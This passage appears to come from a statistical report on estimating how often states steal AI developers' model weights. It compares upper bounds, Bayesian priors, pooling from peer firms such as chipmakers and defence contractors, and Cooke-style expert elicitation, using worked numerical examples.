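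The bound is also easy to check. A developer, its insurer and a regulator may disagree about how capable foreign intelligence services are, but they will all calculate 0.15 from the same count, exposure and confidence level. They could still dispute the count, and the bound would be higher if some thefts have not been discovered yet, some intruders are never caught, or attacks come in clusters.

In his reply to Eddings, Winkler objected that decisions usually have to be made, and that they require a probability. A bound is enough when even the highest rate it allows would be acceptable. A regulator willing to tolerate liver damage in 2.4 of every 1,000 patients could approve the painkiller on a clean study of 1,250. But few governments would tolerate a 14% annual chance that another state steals a developer's weights, so 20 quiet firm-years can't reassure them. The record can't justify an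 expensive security programme either, since it is also compatible with a rate close to zero. Defenders of this view answer that needing a number doesn't add information to the record. If an analyst puts the annual probability at 1%, anyone who knows the bound can see that the drop from 14% rests on something other than those four years, and can ask what.

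## Second view: start from a prior and update it

An insurer needs a probability of theft to set a premium, and an upper bound of 14% a year doesn't provide one. Analysts who take the second view get a probability by starting from a prior and updating it with the 20 firm-years without a confirmed theft.

### The gamma–Poisson update

The usual prior for a rate is the gamma distribution, written Gamma(a, b). It gives each rate λ a weight proportional to

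λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ)

and its mean is a/b. The probability of x thefts in T firm-years is proportional to λ^x × e^(−λT). Multiplying the two adds the exponents:

λ^(a+x−1) × e^(−(b+T)λ)

The posterior is another gamma distribution, Gamma(*a* + *x*, *b* + *T*), with a mean of (*a* + *x*)/(*b* + *T*). The update just adds the observed counts to the prior's parameters, so the prior acts like an earlier record of *a* thefts in *b* firm-years. Engineers value this convenience. Kasperek's *Simple Bayesian Updating by Cross-Entropy Minimization* describes how a Swiss nuclear plant converts the industry's generic priors into distributions that update by simple formulas.

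The analyst calculates an annual probability of theft by averaging over the posterior distribution of the theft rate. The probability that k firms sharing one rate all go a year without a theft is ((b + T)/(b + T + k))^(a+x), and the probability of at least one theft is one minus that.

The table applies this to the running example with four priors that statisticians have proposed for someone who knows nothing about the rate.

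| Prior | As a gamma | Posterior | Mean rate | 95th percentile | One firm, one year | At least one of five firms, one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat on the rate | Gamma(1, 0) | Gamma(1, 20) | 0.050 | 0.15 | 4.8% | 20% |
| Flat on the annual probability (Laplace) | Gamma(1, 1) | Gamma(1, 21) | 0.048 | 0.14 | 4.5% | 19% |
| Jeffreys' prior, 1/√λ | Gamma(½, 0) | Gamma(½, 20) | 0.025 | 0.096 | 2.4% | 11% |
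| 1/λ | Gamma(0, 0) | None | None | None | None | None |

The second row uses Laplace's rule of succession (1774). After y events in n trials, the rule gives a chance of (y + 1)/(n + 2) for an event in the next trial, which here is 1/22 per firm-year. The 95th percentile in the first row equals the zero-event bound.

### Why neutral priors disagree

All four priors are meant to express ignorance, yet Jeffreys' prior gives half the rate that the flat prior does, and the last gives no answer. They differ because a prior that is flat on one scale is not flat on another. The flat prior gives equal weight to equal ranges of λ, so the range from 0.1 to 0.2 counts as much as the range from 0 to 0.1. Jeffreys' prior is flat on the square root of λ. The 1/λ prior is flat on the logarithm, so the range from 0.001 to 0.01 counts as much as the range from 0.01 to 0.1. The statistician R. A. Fisher objected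 to uniform priors for this reason in 1956, according to a survey by Agresti and David Hitchcock.

There is an argument for each scale. Semkow (2023), in *Zero-Class Poisson for Rare-Event Studies*, derives the 1/λ prior from the idea that ignorance shouldn't depend on the unit of time. If an analyst switches units, every rate λ becomes λ′ = λ/q. A prior of λ^d dλ then becomes q^(d+1) × λ′^d dλ′, which has exactly the same form as before only if d is −1. Harold Jeffreys wanted a rule whose results agree under any change of scale, including a switch from the rate to the annual probability. For Poisson counts, his rule gives 1/√λ.

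The 1/λ prior fails when no thefts have been recorded because it gives the same weight to every tenfold range of rates, and there are infinitely many such ranges between zero and 0.01. A single theft would rule out the lowest ranges, but without one the weights still add up to infinity and no posterior exists.

With more events, the choice of prior would hardly matter. For a prior with b = 0, the posterior mean after x thefts is (a + x)/20, so after ten thefts the flat prior would give 0.55 and Jeffreys' prior 0.525, a difference of 5%. After no thefts, the numerator is just a, which the analyst chose.

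Statisticians disagree about which prior to use. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, favour the flat prior. The statistics blog Publishable Stuff (2014) recommends Jeffreys' prior over the 1/λ prior because the former can handle a count of zero. Semkow compared several and preferred a maximum-entropy prior, which is as spread out as a few known facts allow.

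Winkler and colleagues compared standard neutral priors for 20 trials without an event, and the 95th percentile for the event's probability ranged from almost zero to 13%. They conclude that an analysis can't count as objective when these priors disagree this much. The priors are also hard to believe because they are symmetrical, which puts half their weight on probabilities above 50%. An analyst who used one here would be claiming that, before seeing any record, they thought there was a 50% chance that a developer's yearly risk of losing its weights to a state was above 50%.

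### A formula without a stated prior

Quigley and Revie's estimate of 2/(5n), which gives 0.02 here, replaces the choice of a prior with the choice of a probability, q. This is the chance that a second sample of the same size would contain no more events than the first. After a clean record, it is the chance of another clean record. Choosing q fixes the rate λ, because e^(−λT) = q means that λ = −ln(q)/T.

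The rule of three sets q to 5%. Bailey's estimate sets it to 50%, which gives a rate of 0.035. Razzaghi describes this estimate as current practice in explosives testing. Quigley and Revie instead choose the q that minimises the largest expected error. Their simplified formula corresponds to a q of about 67%, which gives a rate of −ln(0.67)/20, or 0.02.

Bayesian methods can produce the same figures. A gamma prior with a = 0.4 and b = 0 gives a posterior mean of 0.02, and the flat prior gives a posterior median of 0.035, which is Bailey's figure. People who use these formulas therefore get the results of particular priors without having to defend those priors.

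### Informative priors

Winkler and colleagues recommend an informative prior, one that expresses what the analyst believes. For the new X-ray dye, which had caused no serious reaction in 167 patients, they use the old dye's risk of 0.15% as the prior mean. They also suppose a 95% chance that the new dye's risk is below 0.75%, five times the old dye's. They fit both beliefs with a beta distribution, which is used for probabilities as the gamma is for rates. The result is Beta(0.042, 27.96), which carries as much weight as data showing 0.042 reactions in 28 patients.

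After the 167 clean patients, the posterior mean is 0.022% and the 95th percentile is 0.11%, whereas the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%. Varying the prior's strength from the equivalent of one patient to 5,000, with its mean fixed, never raised the 95th percentile above 0.4%.

The upper limit is robust, but the posterior mean depends heavily on the shape of the prior. If the new dye were as risky as the old one, a clean record in 167 patients would still have a 78% chance of occurring, so it is weak evidence that the new dye is safer. Yet the estimate fell sevenfold, because the prior, Beta(0.042, 27.96), puts about two thirds of its weight on risks below one in a million. That was not one of the two beliefs used to choose it. Another prior, roughly Beta(0.22, 147), fits the same two beliefs and gives a posterior mean of 0.07%, three times as high. Asking for the median as well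 would have distinguished the two priors, since it is about one in 5,000 for the second and below one in 100 million for the first.

For AI developers, the prior would have to come from sources such as other firms' records or expert judgment. An analyst might settle on a mean of 0.02 thefts per firm-year but be unsure about everything else.

### The constrained noninformative prior

Nuclear engineers are often in that position, and they have a standard way to choose the shape. Atwood (1994), in *Constrained Noninformative Priors*, a report for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, keeps the mean, λ₀, and otherwise makes the prior as close as possible to flat on the scale where Jeffreys' prior is flat. For a Poisson rate, this gives Gamma(½, 1/(2λ₀)). With a mean of 0.02, the prior is Gamma(½, 25), equivalent to half a theft in 25 firm-years. Adding the 20 clean firm-years gives Gamma(½,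 45), with a mean of 0.011 and a 95th percentile of 0.043.

Atwood developed the method because neutral priors had produced absurd results. He was studying an emergency cooling system in boiling water reactors, and seven years of pooled data gave a 5.8% chance that the system would fail when needed. When he estimated each year separately with Jeffreys' prior, every estimate was higher than 5.8%, because that prior has a mean of one half and each year had too little data to outweigh it. Constrained priors, with means taken from the pooled data, gave yearly estimates close to 5.8%.

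Kelly, Youngblood and Vedros (2010), in *Minimally Informative Prior Distributions for PSA*, object that this prior responds too slowly when failures are more common than expected. In their example, a pump with an expected failure probability of 0.001 fails in 25 of its next 50 starts. With the constrained prior, the estimate would rise to only about 0.05, a tenth of the estimate with Jeffreys' prior. It would rise so little because the constrained prior has a light tail, meaning it gives almost no weight to very high failure probabilities.

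The same thing could happen with developers. An analyst who started from a mean of 0.001 and then learned of three thefts in the 20 firm-years would estimate a rate of 0.007, although the observed rate was 0.15. Kelly and colleagues compare several replacements for such a prior. One combines a prior for normal performance with a prior for a degraded state, which they give a 1% chance. Another is a heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution, which moderates the estimate when the data roughly agree with it and has little influence when they don't. In their example, zero or one failure is consistent with the prior, so the heavy tail would matter less if no thefts were known than if several old ones came to light.

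### Conservative Bayesian inference

Another safety practice, conservative Bayesian inference, avoids choosing a complete prior. Bishop, Strigini and colleagues developed it for safety-critical software, such as reactor shutdown systems. The assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence supports, considers every prior consistent with them, and reports the worst posterior result that any of those priors gives. One such belief, from *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018), is 90% confidence that a robot's chance of catastrophic failure is below 0.001.

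Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that a developer's rate is at most 0.01 and has no view about the other 10%. The worst prior, meaning the one that gives the highest posterior mean, puts the whole 90% at exactly 0.01, the highest rate the analyst's belief allows. Putting the other 10% at a very high rate would raise the average most, but the clean record almost rules such a rate out. A rate just above 0.01 fits the record well but barely raises the average. The worst choice is exactly 1/T above the resulting posterior mean, which puts the 10% at about 0.06 and the posterior mean at 0.012. If the analyst were only 50% sure, the worst-case mean would be 0.024. Without any stated belief, it would have no upper limit.

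This kind of caution requires a lot of evidence. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate how many demands software must handle without failure before an assessor can claim a 99% chance that it will handle the next 46. With a uniform prior, it must handle 4,602. When the assessor states only three of the probabilities that this prior implies, the worst case requires 46,861 in one version of the calculation.

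The worst prior also depends on the question. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), which applies the method to autonomous vehicles, warns that reusing one question's worst prior for another leads to answers that are too optimistic. In the example above, the prior that gives the highest mean leaves a 4% chance that the rate exceeds 0.01. Another prior that fits the same belief puts its 10% just above 0.01 and leaves that chance at 10%.

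After one discovered theft, the calculation would no longer limit how high the rate could be. The worst prior would put its 90% at a rate of zero, which the theft rules out, and the remaining 10% could sit at any other rate. Salako and Muhammad describe the same result for software after a single failure. They don't consider it too cautious, because the assessor's stated beliefs don't rule out the worst case. To avoid it, the assessor also needs evidence that the software is very reliable but not perfect.

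### Whether the prior is the answer

The main objection to the second view is that the posterior only repeats the prior. For a clean record, the posterior mean is the prior mean multiplied by b/(b + 20). The next table uses constrained noninformative priors with very different means.

| Prior mean | b | Posterior mean | 95th percentile | One firm, one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 500 | 0.00096 | 0.0037 | 0.1% |
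| 0.01 | 50 | 0.0071 | 0.027 | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.020 | 0.077 | 1.9% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.024 | 0.094 | 2.4% |

Priors that differed by a factor of 1,000 lead to posteriors that differ by a factor of 25, with most of the narrowing among the highest priors. Analysts who started at 0.1 and 1 end up almost in agreement. Those who started at 0.001 and 0.01 still differ by a factor of seven, and the lower estimate moved by only 4%. So the objection holds for analysts who already thought theft was rare but mostly fails for those who thought it was common.

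Bayesians reply with sensitivity analysis, repeating the calculation with different priors to see which decisions change. For a policy that pays $100 million if weights are stolen, the expected annual payout in the table ranges from about $0.1 million to $2.4 million. A premium of $3 million would cover that payout in every row, but a premium of $0.5 million would cover it only for an insurer whose prior mean was below about 0.006. Two insurers who disagree about the lower premium can therefore trace their disagreement to their priors.

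The value of a sensitivity analysis depends on the range of priors in it, and all four rows use the same shape, with a = ½. With the flat prior, the expected payout is $4.8 million, which the $3 million premium no longer covers. Varying the prior also doesn't test the Poisson model or the count of zero. Salako and Muhammad cite work on software in which small departures from independence changed the conservative results significantly. An analyst who can't choose among the priors can report the whole range of results, which is one form of the fifth view.

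### Reporting a prior

Readers can check a Bayesian estimate only if they have enough information to redo it with a prior of their own. For thefts of model weights, the analyst should:

1. Give the definition of a compromise, the count x and the exposure T separately from the prior.
2. Give a and b, with the source of each. Ideally the analyst fixes them before seeing the count. Everyone already knows that this count is zero, so the analyst should say whether they would have chosen the same prior if it had been two.
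3. Give the prior's mean, median and 95th percentile, and check that they are all believable.
4. Show the same figures for the posterior alongside them.
5. Give the chance of the actual record under the prior, which for zero events is (b/(b + T))^a. A very small value means that the prior and the record conflict.
6. Repeat the calculation with prior means ten times higher and ten times lower, and with at least one other shape.
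7. Say how far one newly discovered theft would move the estimate.

The report's constrained prior with a mean of 0.02 would have a = ½ and b = 25, with a median of 0.009 and a 95th percentile of 0.077. Under this prior, the clean record had a 75% chance. The posterior has a mean of 0.011, a median of 0.005 and a 95th percentile of 0.043. A single theft discovered in those 20 firm-years would triple the posterior mean to 0.033. Prior means of 0.002 and 0.2 lead to posterior means of 0.002 and 0.022, and the flat prior leads to 0.05.

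## Third view: borrow from comparable firms

The prior in the second view needed a mean, which analysts cannot estimate from 20 firm-years without a theft. Those who take the third view estimate it from the records of firms that resemble AI developers. Defence contractors, semiconductor companies and large technology firms also hold secrets that foreign intelligence services want, and they have held them for far longer than four years. Estimating one firm's rate partly from the records of similar firms is called pooling.

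A hierarchical model estimates AI developers' compromise rate from both the peers' average rate and the developers' own record. The variation among the peers determines how much weight the model gives to each source.

### Three levels

The model has one line for each level, where "~" means "is drawn from":

x ~ Poisson(λT)

λ ~ Gamma(a, a/m)

ln m ~ Normal(μ, σ²)

The first line describes the number of compromises, x, at a firm with rate λ observed for T years. The second describes how rates vary among firms in one sector, where m is the sector's average and a larger a means that its firms are more alike. The third describes how the averages vary across sectors, where σ measures how far apart they are. The analyst then needs priors for a, μ and σ, called hyperpriors.

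Each firm's record affects the estimates for other firms through these levels. A long period with no known intrusions at one chip company lowers the estimated average rate for chip companies, which lowers the estimate for every other chip company and, more weakly, for firms in other sectors.

Borrowing from comparable firms depends on exchangeability. Firms are exchangeable if swapping their names would not change what the analyst believes about their rates before seeing their records. Their rates can still differ. Ten chip companies are exchangeable even if the analyst is certain that some are much easier to rob than others, as long as the analyst has no idea which. If the analyst learns that one of them makes the most advanced chips and attracts more spies, that company is no longer exchangeable with the other nine. The three-level model assumes that firms are exchangeable within a sector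 and that the sectors are exchangeable with one another.

### Shrinkage

Suppose the peers' records have settled the distribution of firm rates at Gamma(a, b). By the update rule from the second view, a firm with x compromises in T years has a posterior mean of (a + x)/(b + T). That fraction splits into two parts:

(a + x)/(b + T) = [b/(b + T)] × (a/b) + [T/(b + T)] × (x/T)

The estimate is a weighted average of the group's average rate, a/b, and the firm's own crude rate, x/T, with weight T/(b + T) on the firm's own rate. Statisticians call this pull towards the group's average "shrinkage".

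The variance of the gamma distribution is its mean divided by b, so b is large when the peers have similar rates and small when they differ widely. Although b is measured in years, it is not the number of years of peer data, and a thousand firm-years of data can still produce a small b.

In *Bayesian Modeling of Population Variability*, Kelly and Atwood (2008) fitted a gamma distribution to 23 records of nuclear plants losing their outside power supply, with 29 losses in about 332 years. The fitted distribution, Gamma(2.1, 23), has a mean of 0.09 losses a year. Using it changes the estimated rate for a plant with five losses in 21.5 years from a crude 0.23 a year to 0.16, and for a plant with none in 26.3 years from zero to 0.043.

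### An illustrative example

Suppose the peers' rates follow a Gamma(2, 20) distribution, with a mean of 0.10 thefts per firm-year. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from any sector's record.

For one developer with four years and no known theft, the estimated rate falls only from 0.10 to 2/24, or 0.083, because the developer's own record gets a sixth of the weight. Its annual probability of a theft is 7.8%. If the analyst treats all five developers as sharing a single rate, the exposure is 20 firm-years and the estimate falls to 2/40, or 0.05. The 95th percentile is 0.12, and the annual probability for one firm is 4.8%. Since b and T are both 20, the prior gets as much weight as all the data on AI developers.

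The two estimates differ because they make opposite assumptions about whether one developer's record is evidence about the others. The first treats each developer as a separate draw from the peers, so quiet years at Google don't change the estimate for OpenAI. The second treats a quiet year at one developer as equally strong evidence about all five. The chance of at least one theft among the five in a year is 34% under the first assumption and 21% under the second. A full three-level model would usually give a figure between these two, because it would count the other four developers' records as evidence about the fifth, but weaker evidence than the fifth's own record.

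The spread among the peers' rates matters as much as their average. With the mean held at 0.10, the estimate for the five as a class would be 0.091 if the peers had similar rates, following Gamma(20, 200), but 0.02 if their rates varied widely, following Gamma(½, 5).

### How nuclear engineers pool

Nuclear engineers have pooled records for decades, because a single plant may run for years without a given component failing. *On a Two-Stage Bayesian Procedure for Determining Failure Rates from Experiential Data* (Kaplan, 1983) applied Bayes' theorem twice, first to build a generic distribution of failure rates from many machines and then to adapt it to the machine in question. Analysts used this method in risk assessments for several American utilities. South Korea had few records of its own at first, and its risk analyses quoted foreign data directly. *Design of Korean nuclear reliability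 data-base network using a two-stage Bayesian concept* proposed using Kaplan's procedure to develop estimates specific to Korean plants.

There is good evidence that pooling helps on average. *Application of Stein and related parametric empirical Bayes estimators*, a study of an American reliability database, found in theory and in simulations that a pooled estimator can perform significantly better than estimating each rate separately. But an estimator that does better across a group can do worse for an unusual member, which matters to an insurer with one developer as a client.

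The peers' influence should also fade as a firm's own record grows. In *A non-parametric two-stage Bayesian model using Dirichlet distribution*, Bunea, Cooke and colleagues (2003) tested this on a made-up plant that had no failures, with four peers that had many. Adding the peers raised the plant's estimated failure rate by 18% after 100 hours of operation and by about 5% after 1,000 hours. After 10,000 hours, it made no visible difference.

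In another test, they gave five plants five failures each and a sixth plant none, over equal periods. The sixth plant resembles an AI developer with no known intrusions among peers that have some. Their method estimated a failure rate for the sixth plant more than twice as high as an older pooling method did from the same data. The older method, by Vaurio, is a form of empirical Bayes, which fits the prior to the group's records instead of placing a prior on its parameters. It cannot run if every count in the group is zero, so it would be useless on the five developers alone.

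The choice of distribution can matter even more. Kelly and Atwood reanalysed failure rates for digital control equipment, which varied hugely between sources. The population's mean rate was 0.09 with a gamma distribution, but 1.1 with a lognormal distribution and vague hyperpriors. The lognormal mean was above that distribution's 95th percentile. The medians were close, at 0.011 for the gamma and 0.007 for the lognormal, and Kelly and Atwood suggest that the median may represent such a population better. An insurer can't just use the median, though, because its expected payout depends on the mean.

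### Pooling in cyber insurance

Cyber insurers already pool in a rough way, since they often set premiums from a firm's revenue and industry together with expert judgment. Awiszus, Knispel and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance*, describe a more formal version. The insurer sorts firms into groups by traits such as sector, size and security level, and gives each group a rate of the form

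λ(t) = exp(f(traits) + g(t))

where f captures the traits and g captures change over time. Because the terms sit inside an exponential, they multiply the rate. If strong security lowers f by 0.7, it halves the rate of incidents. Finer groups contain more similar firms but leave less data in each, so the insurer has to trade one against the other.

*The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022) found that the frequency and severity of recorded incidents depended on the business sector and the type of threat. It also recommended that regulators tailor their reporting categories to each sector. Different categories would make it harder to pool data across sectors.

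Two other studies test what company traits can predict. *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment Using Insurtech-Empowered Risk Factors* (Guo, Zhang and Quan, 2025) combined public and proprietary incident databases with 527 traits of the affected companies, including customer reviews, to produce a final dataset of 39,636 firm-years. Adding these traits gave better predictions than revenue and industry alone. The models predicted the types of incident a firm had with reasonable accuracy, but predicting the number of incidents remained difficult. *Incident-Specific Cyber Insurance* (Chong, Linders and colleagues, 2023) used 103,061 incidents recorded up to September 2018 to estimate how likely each type of incident was, given that one had occurred.

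Neither study gives the rate that an analyst of AI developers needs. Chong and colleagues start from an incident that has already happened. Guo and colleagues also built their firm-years from incident records, so their data appear to contain no firm-years without an incident. An analyst can use such data to help predict whether an incident at a chip company will be a data breach or an extortion attempt, but not to estimate how often chip companies have incidents.

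### Known cases and missing denominators

The best-known intrusions at peer firms have the same problem. The evidence for the five cases in the table comes from guilty pleas announced by the U.S. Department of Justice or from the firms' own statements.

| Firm | What happened | Exposure needed for a rate |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing (defence) | Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, admitted in 2016 that he had conspired with two people in China to steal military data from American contractors, including Boeing, between 2008 and 2014 | Firm-years of all contractors with comparable military designs |
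| Lockheed Martin (defence) | The company reported a "significant and tenacious" attack in May 2011 and said that it had lost no customer, programme or employee data | The number of serious attempts on defence contractors, since this one apparently failed |
| ASML (chipmaking equipment) | The company found intruders in a limited part of its systems in 2015, could not be certain who they were and found no evidence that they had taken valuable files | Firm-years of all makers of advanced chipmaking equipment |
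| Micron (memory chips) | UMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker, pleaded guilty in 2020 to stealing a trade secret, after hiring people from Micron's Taiwanese subsidiary | Firm-years of all memory chip makers exposed to theft by departing staff |
| Microsoft (technology) | A group that Microsoft linked to the Russian state broke in from late 2023, read senior leaders' emails and later reached some source code | Firm-years of all large software and cloud companies |

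None of these cases comes with a count of similar firms that had no intrusion, and leaving those firms out can greatly inflate the estimated rate. Suppose a sector has 50 firms, and five of them suffer one theft each over ten years. The rate is five thefts in 500 firm-years, or 0.01 per firm-year. An analyst who includes only the five firms that made the news divides the same five thefts by 50 firm-years and gets 0.10.

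The numerators also need work. The example's definition covers only the theft of weights by a state. Peer firms have no weights, so the analyst has to choose an equivalent, such as a state's theft of a firm's most valuable technical secrets. Only the Microsoft intrusion is attributed to a state, and the source code involved may not be the company's most valuable secret. Other famous cases also complicate the count. Operation Aurora and SolarWinds each hit many firms at once, and the intruders at the chipmaker NXP went unnoticed for years. The table therefore can't supply a sector rate.

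### Choosing the reference class

A developer such as Anthropic is a software company, a large user of cloud computing, a research organisation and a firm with secrets of military interest. Each of these groups could serve as the reference class, the set of cases whose average the analyst applies to the developer, and each could have a different rate of compromise. An analyst can therefore push the estimate up by choosing firms that spies are known to have targeted, or down by choosing all software companies.

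Adding traits to the model, as Awiszus and colleagues describe, is a partial answer. The analyst then has to claim only that AI developers are exchangeable with firms of the same size, security level and value to a foreign state, rather than with chip companies in general. That is easier to believe, but the model can adjust only for traits that vary among the peers. A developer's most valuable asset is a set of files that gives whoever copies it a working product, whereas someone who steals a chip design still needs a factory, or a whole industry if the design is for an aircraft. If no peer holds anything comparable, the analyst can't use the peers' records to estimate how much that feature raises the rate.

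The developers may also differ from their peers in ways that lower the rate. They are younger and have had less time to accumulate forgotten computers and old accounts of the kind that let intruders into Microsoft. The peers' records alone don't show which differences matter more.

### Too few sectors

AI developers are better described as a fourth sector than as more firms in an existing one. The prior for their average rate then depends on σ, the spread between sectors, which an analyst with data only on defence, chips and technology must estimate from three sectors.

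More years of data would not solve this. Bunea, Charitos and colleagues (2003), in *Two-stage Bayesian models*, point out that with only about ten plants, the hyperprior still influences the result however long the plants run. Longer observation makes the estimate of each plant's rate more precise, but the analyst still has only ten rates to infer the distribution they came from, and the problem is worse with three sectors.

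Standard methods can also fail without warning. Chung, Gelman and colleagues (2015) note in *Weakly Informative Prior for Point Estimation of Covariance Matrices in Hierarchical Models* that when there are few groups, maximum likelihood estimates of how much they vary are often degenerate. The estimated spread can be exactly zero, in which case the model would treat the three sectors as identical and apply their average to AI developers with far too much confidence.

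In *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, Gelman (2006) found serious problems with the inverse-gamma priors that many analysts had used for the spread because they seemed neutral. He recommended a uniform prior on the standard deviation in general and, when there are few groups, a half-t prior, which gives more weight to smaller values. A 2018 post on his blog, *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation*, prefers a half-normal prior with a scale of one. A later post, *Fitting multilevel models when the number of groups is small* (2019), warns that flat priors can cause serious problems and advises analysts to think hard about how large the differences between groups could be.

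The running example shows how much the estimate depends on that judgment. Suppose the typical sector has an average rate of 0.10 and the five developers share one rate. If σ is 0.3, 95% of sectors have averages between 0.056 and 0.18, and the developers' clean record lowers their estimate only to 0.089. If σ is 1, the range is 0.014 to 0.71 and the estimate falls to 0.049. If σ is 2, the estimate is 0.025. A half-normal prior with a scale of one allows all three values, though it gives a σ of 2 or more only about a 5% chance. An analyst who uses the peers to avoid choosing a prior for the rate therefore still has to choose one for σ.

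### Letting the record overrule the peers

A robust mixture prior allows for the possibility that the analyst chose the wrong peers. The analyst might put 80% of the weight on the peers' distribution, Gamma(2, 20), and 20% on a much wider one, such as Gamma(½, 5). Bayes' rule then updates both distributions and their weights, so the distribution that predicted the record less well loses weight.

The probability of 20 clean firm-years was 25% under the peer distribution and 45% under the wide distribution. The peers' weight therefore falls from 80% to 69%, and the estimate for the five developers as a class is 0.041 instead of 0.05. The adjustment is small because the developers' record does not conflict much with the peers' record.

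If the peer distribution were Gamma(10, 20), with a mean of 0.50, it would conflict severely with the clean record. The probability of a clean record under that distribution would be only one in 1,000, so its weight in the mixture would fall below 1%. The mixture's estimate would be 0.022, compared with 0.25 from the peer distribution alone.

But when the record is clean, a robust prior can correct for peers whose rates are much too high but not for peers whose rates are too low, which is the more dangerous error for a security team. If the peers had a mean of 0.001, from Gamma(2, 2000), twenty quiet firm-years would fit that rate almost perfectly. The peers' weight would rise to 90% and the estimate would be 0.003. If AI developers were far more attractive targets than those peers, nothing in the record would reveal the mistake until someone discovered a theft.

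### Showing several classes

Since no class is clearly right, the analyst can publish results for several. The classes below are illustrative, and the calculations use one rate for all five developers.

| Peers' distribution | Peers' mean rate | Chance of 20 clean firm-years | Developers' estimated rate | One firm, one year | At least one of five firms, one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma(2, 200) | 0.01 | 83% | 0.009 | 0.9% | 4.4% |
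| Gamma(2, 20) | 0.10 | 25% | 0.05 | 4.8% | 21% |
| Gamma(2, 4) | 0.50 | 2.8% | 0.083 | 7.8% | 32% |

The peers' means differ by a factor of 50, but the developers' estimates differ by only a factor of nine. Most of that narrowing comes from the bottom row, where the clean record pulls the estimate well below the peers' mean. The estimate in the top row hardly changes, so a developer that wants a low figure can still get one by choosing peers with a low mean.

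Publishing the rows side by side at least makes that choice visible. A regulator who sees only an annual probability of 0.9% can't tell whether the developer is well protected or was compared with firms that few spies care about. If the peers' mean is shown too, the regulator can ask which firms were included, who counted the ones with no known intrusions, and whether a foreign government would want what the peers hold as much as it wants the developer's model weights.

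## Fourth view: ask experts in a structured way

An analyst who estimates the rate from comparable firms has to judge how much more a foreign government wants model weights than chip designs, without any record that shows this. Analysts who take the fourth view ask people with relevant experience to make such judgments, such as former intelligence officers, investigators of past intrusions and the developers' own security staff. Some of these people know how often intelligence services attempt operations of this kind and how the services usually get in. They can also estimate how many thefts have happened in total, including thefts that a count misses because nobody confirmed them.

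Informal conversations with experts produce concern, but not a rate that an insurer could use to set a premium. For example, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported on a meeting where participants worried that weak security left many frontier developers open to undetected compromise. Under an elicitation protocol, each expert gives numbers for the same precisely worded question, and the analyst decides in advance how to combine them.

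### From three quantiles to a rate

For the running example, the question might be how many times a state would copy model weights in 1,000 firm-years like those of the five developers in 2026, including thefts no one discovered. Whole numbers of thefts are easier to think about than small decimals. Each expert gives a median, a 5th percentile and a 95th percentile. If one expert answers 10, 1 and 100, the rates are 0.01, 0.001 and 0.1 per firm-year.

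The outer figures are each a factor of ten from the median, so a lognormal distribution fits all three. This is a normal distribution for the logarithm of the rate, and its 95th percentile lies 1.645 standard deviations above its median:

μ = ln(0.01)

σ = ln(0.10/0.01)/1.645 = 1.40

The mean rate is e^(μ + σ²/2), or 0.027, well above the median of 0.01 because the distribution has a long upper tail. Averaging 1 − e^(−λ) over the distribution gives a 2.5% annual probability that a given firm is compromised and, if all five firms share the same rate, a 10% probability that at least one is. An insurer who used only the expert's median would estimate 1.0% for one firm and charge less than half as much.

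The choice of curve affects the lower tail more than the mean here. A gamma distribution with the same median and 95th percentile has a mean of 0.025, but its 5th percentile is about 0.00005, a twentieth of the expert's estimate for that percentile. The analyst should show experts the fitted curve, since they may disagree with its implications.

### Cooke's classical model

When several experts answer, the analyst has to combine their distributions. The classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed at Delft University of Technology, does this by giving more weight to experts who do better on a test.

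The test consists of seed questions, often about ten, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn but the experts don't. For cyber risk, the analyst might ask what share of the intrusions in an unpublished set of investigations began with a stolen password. The experts give the same three quantiles for each seed question as for the rate of theft.

Three quantiles divide the possible answers into four ranges. For a well-calibrated expert, 5% of the true answers should fall below the 5th percentile, 45% between that and the median, 45% between the median and the 95th percentile, and 5% above it. If pᵢ are these expected shares and sᵢ are the shares observed over N seed questions, the discrepancy is

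D = 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a discrepancy of at least D by chance, calculated from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score near 1 is good, and a score near 0 means chance alone is a poor explanation for the expert's errors.

Someone could be well calibrated by giving uselessly wide ranges, so Cooke adds an information score. The analyst sets a range wide enough to hold every expert's answers and calculates the share rᵢ of it that each of an expert's four ranges covers, usually on a logarithmic scale when the answers span several powers of ten. The score is

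Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ)

and it rises as the expert's quantiles move closer together. The analyst averages it over the seed questions.

An expert's weight is the calibration score times the information score, or zero if calibration falls below a cutoff. The analyst rescales the weights to add up to one and uses them to average the experts' distributions. The table shows three imaginary experts who each answered ten seed questions, using a cutoff of 0.05. Their information scores come from their distributions for the rate, measured over a range from 0.0001 to 1, on the assumption that each expert was just as informative on the seed questions.

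| Expert | 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of the rate | Seed answers in each of the four ranges | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001, 0.01, 0.10 | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 64% |
| B | 0.005, 0.01, 0.02 | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 1.40 | 36% |
| C | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.42 | 0% |

With these weights and lognormal curves, one firm's annual probability of a theft is 2.0%. With equal weights it is 4.6%, so dropping C more than halves the estimate. B kept a third of the weight even though four of the ten seed answers fell outside B's 90% ranges, when a calibrated expert would expect one. Ten questions are enough to detect severe overconfidence like C's, but they can't reliably detect milder overconfidence.

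### Whether the weights help

In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke tested performance weighting on 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. They set the weights using 80% of each study's seed questions and scored the combined distributions on the remaining 20%. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about one time in 1,000 if the two methods were equally good.

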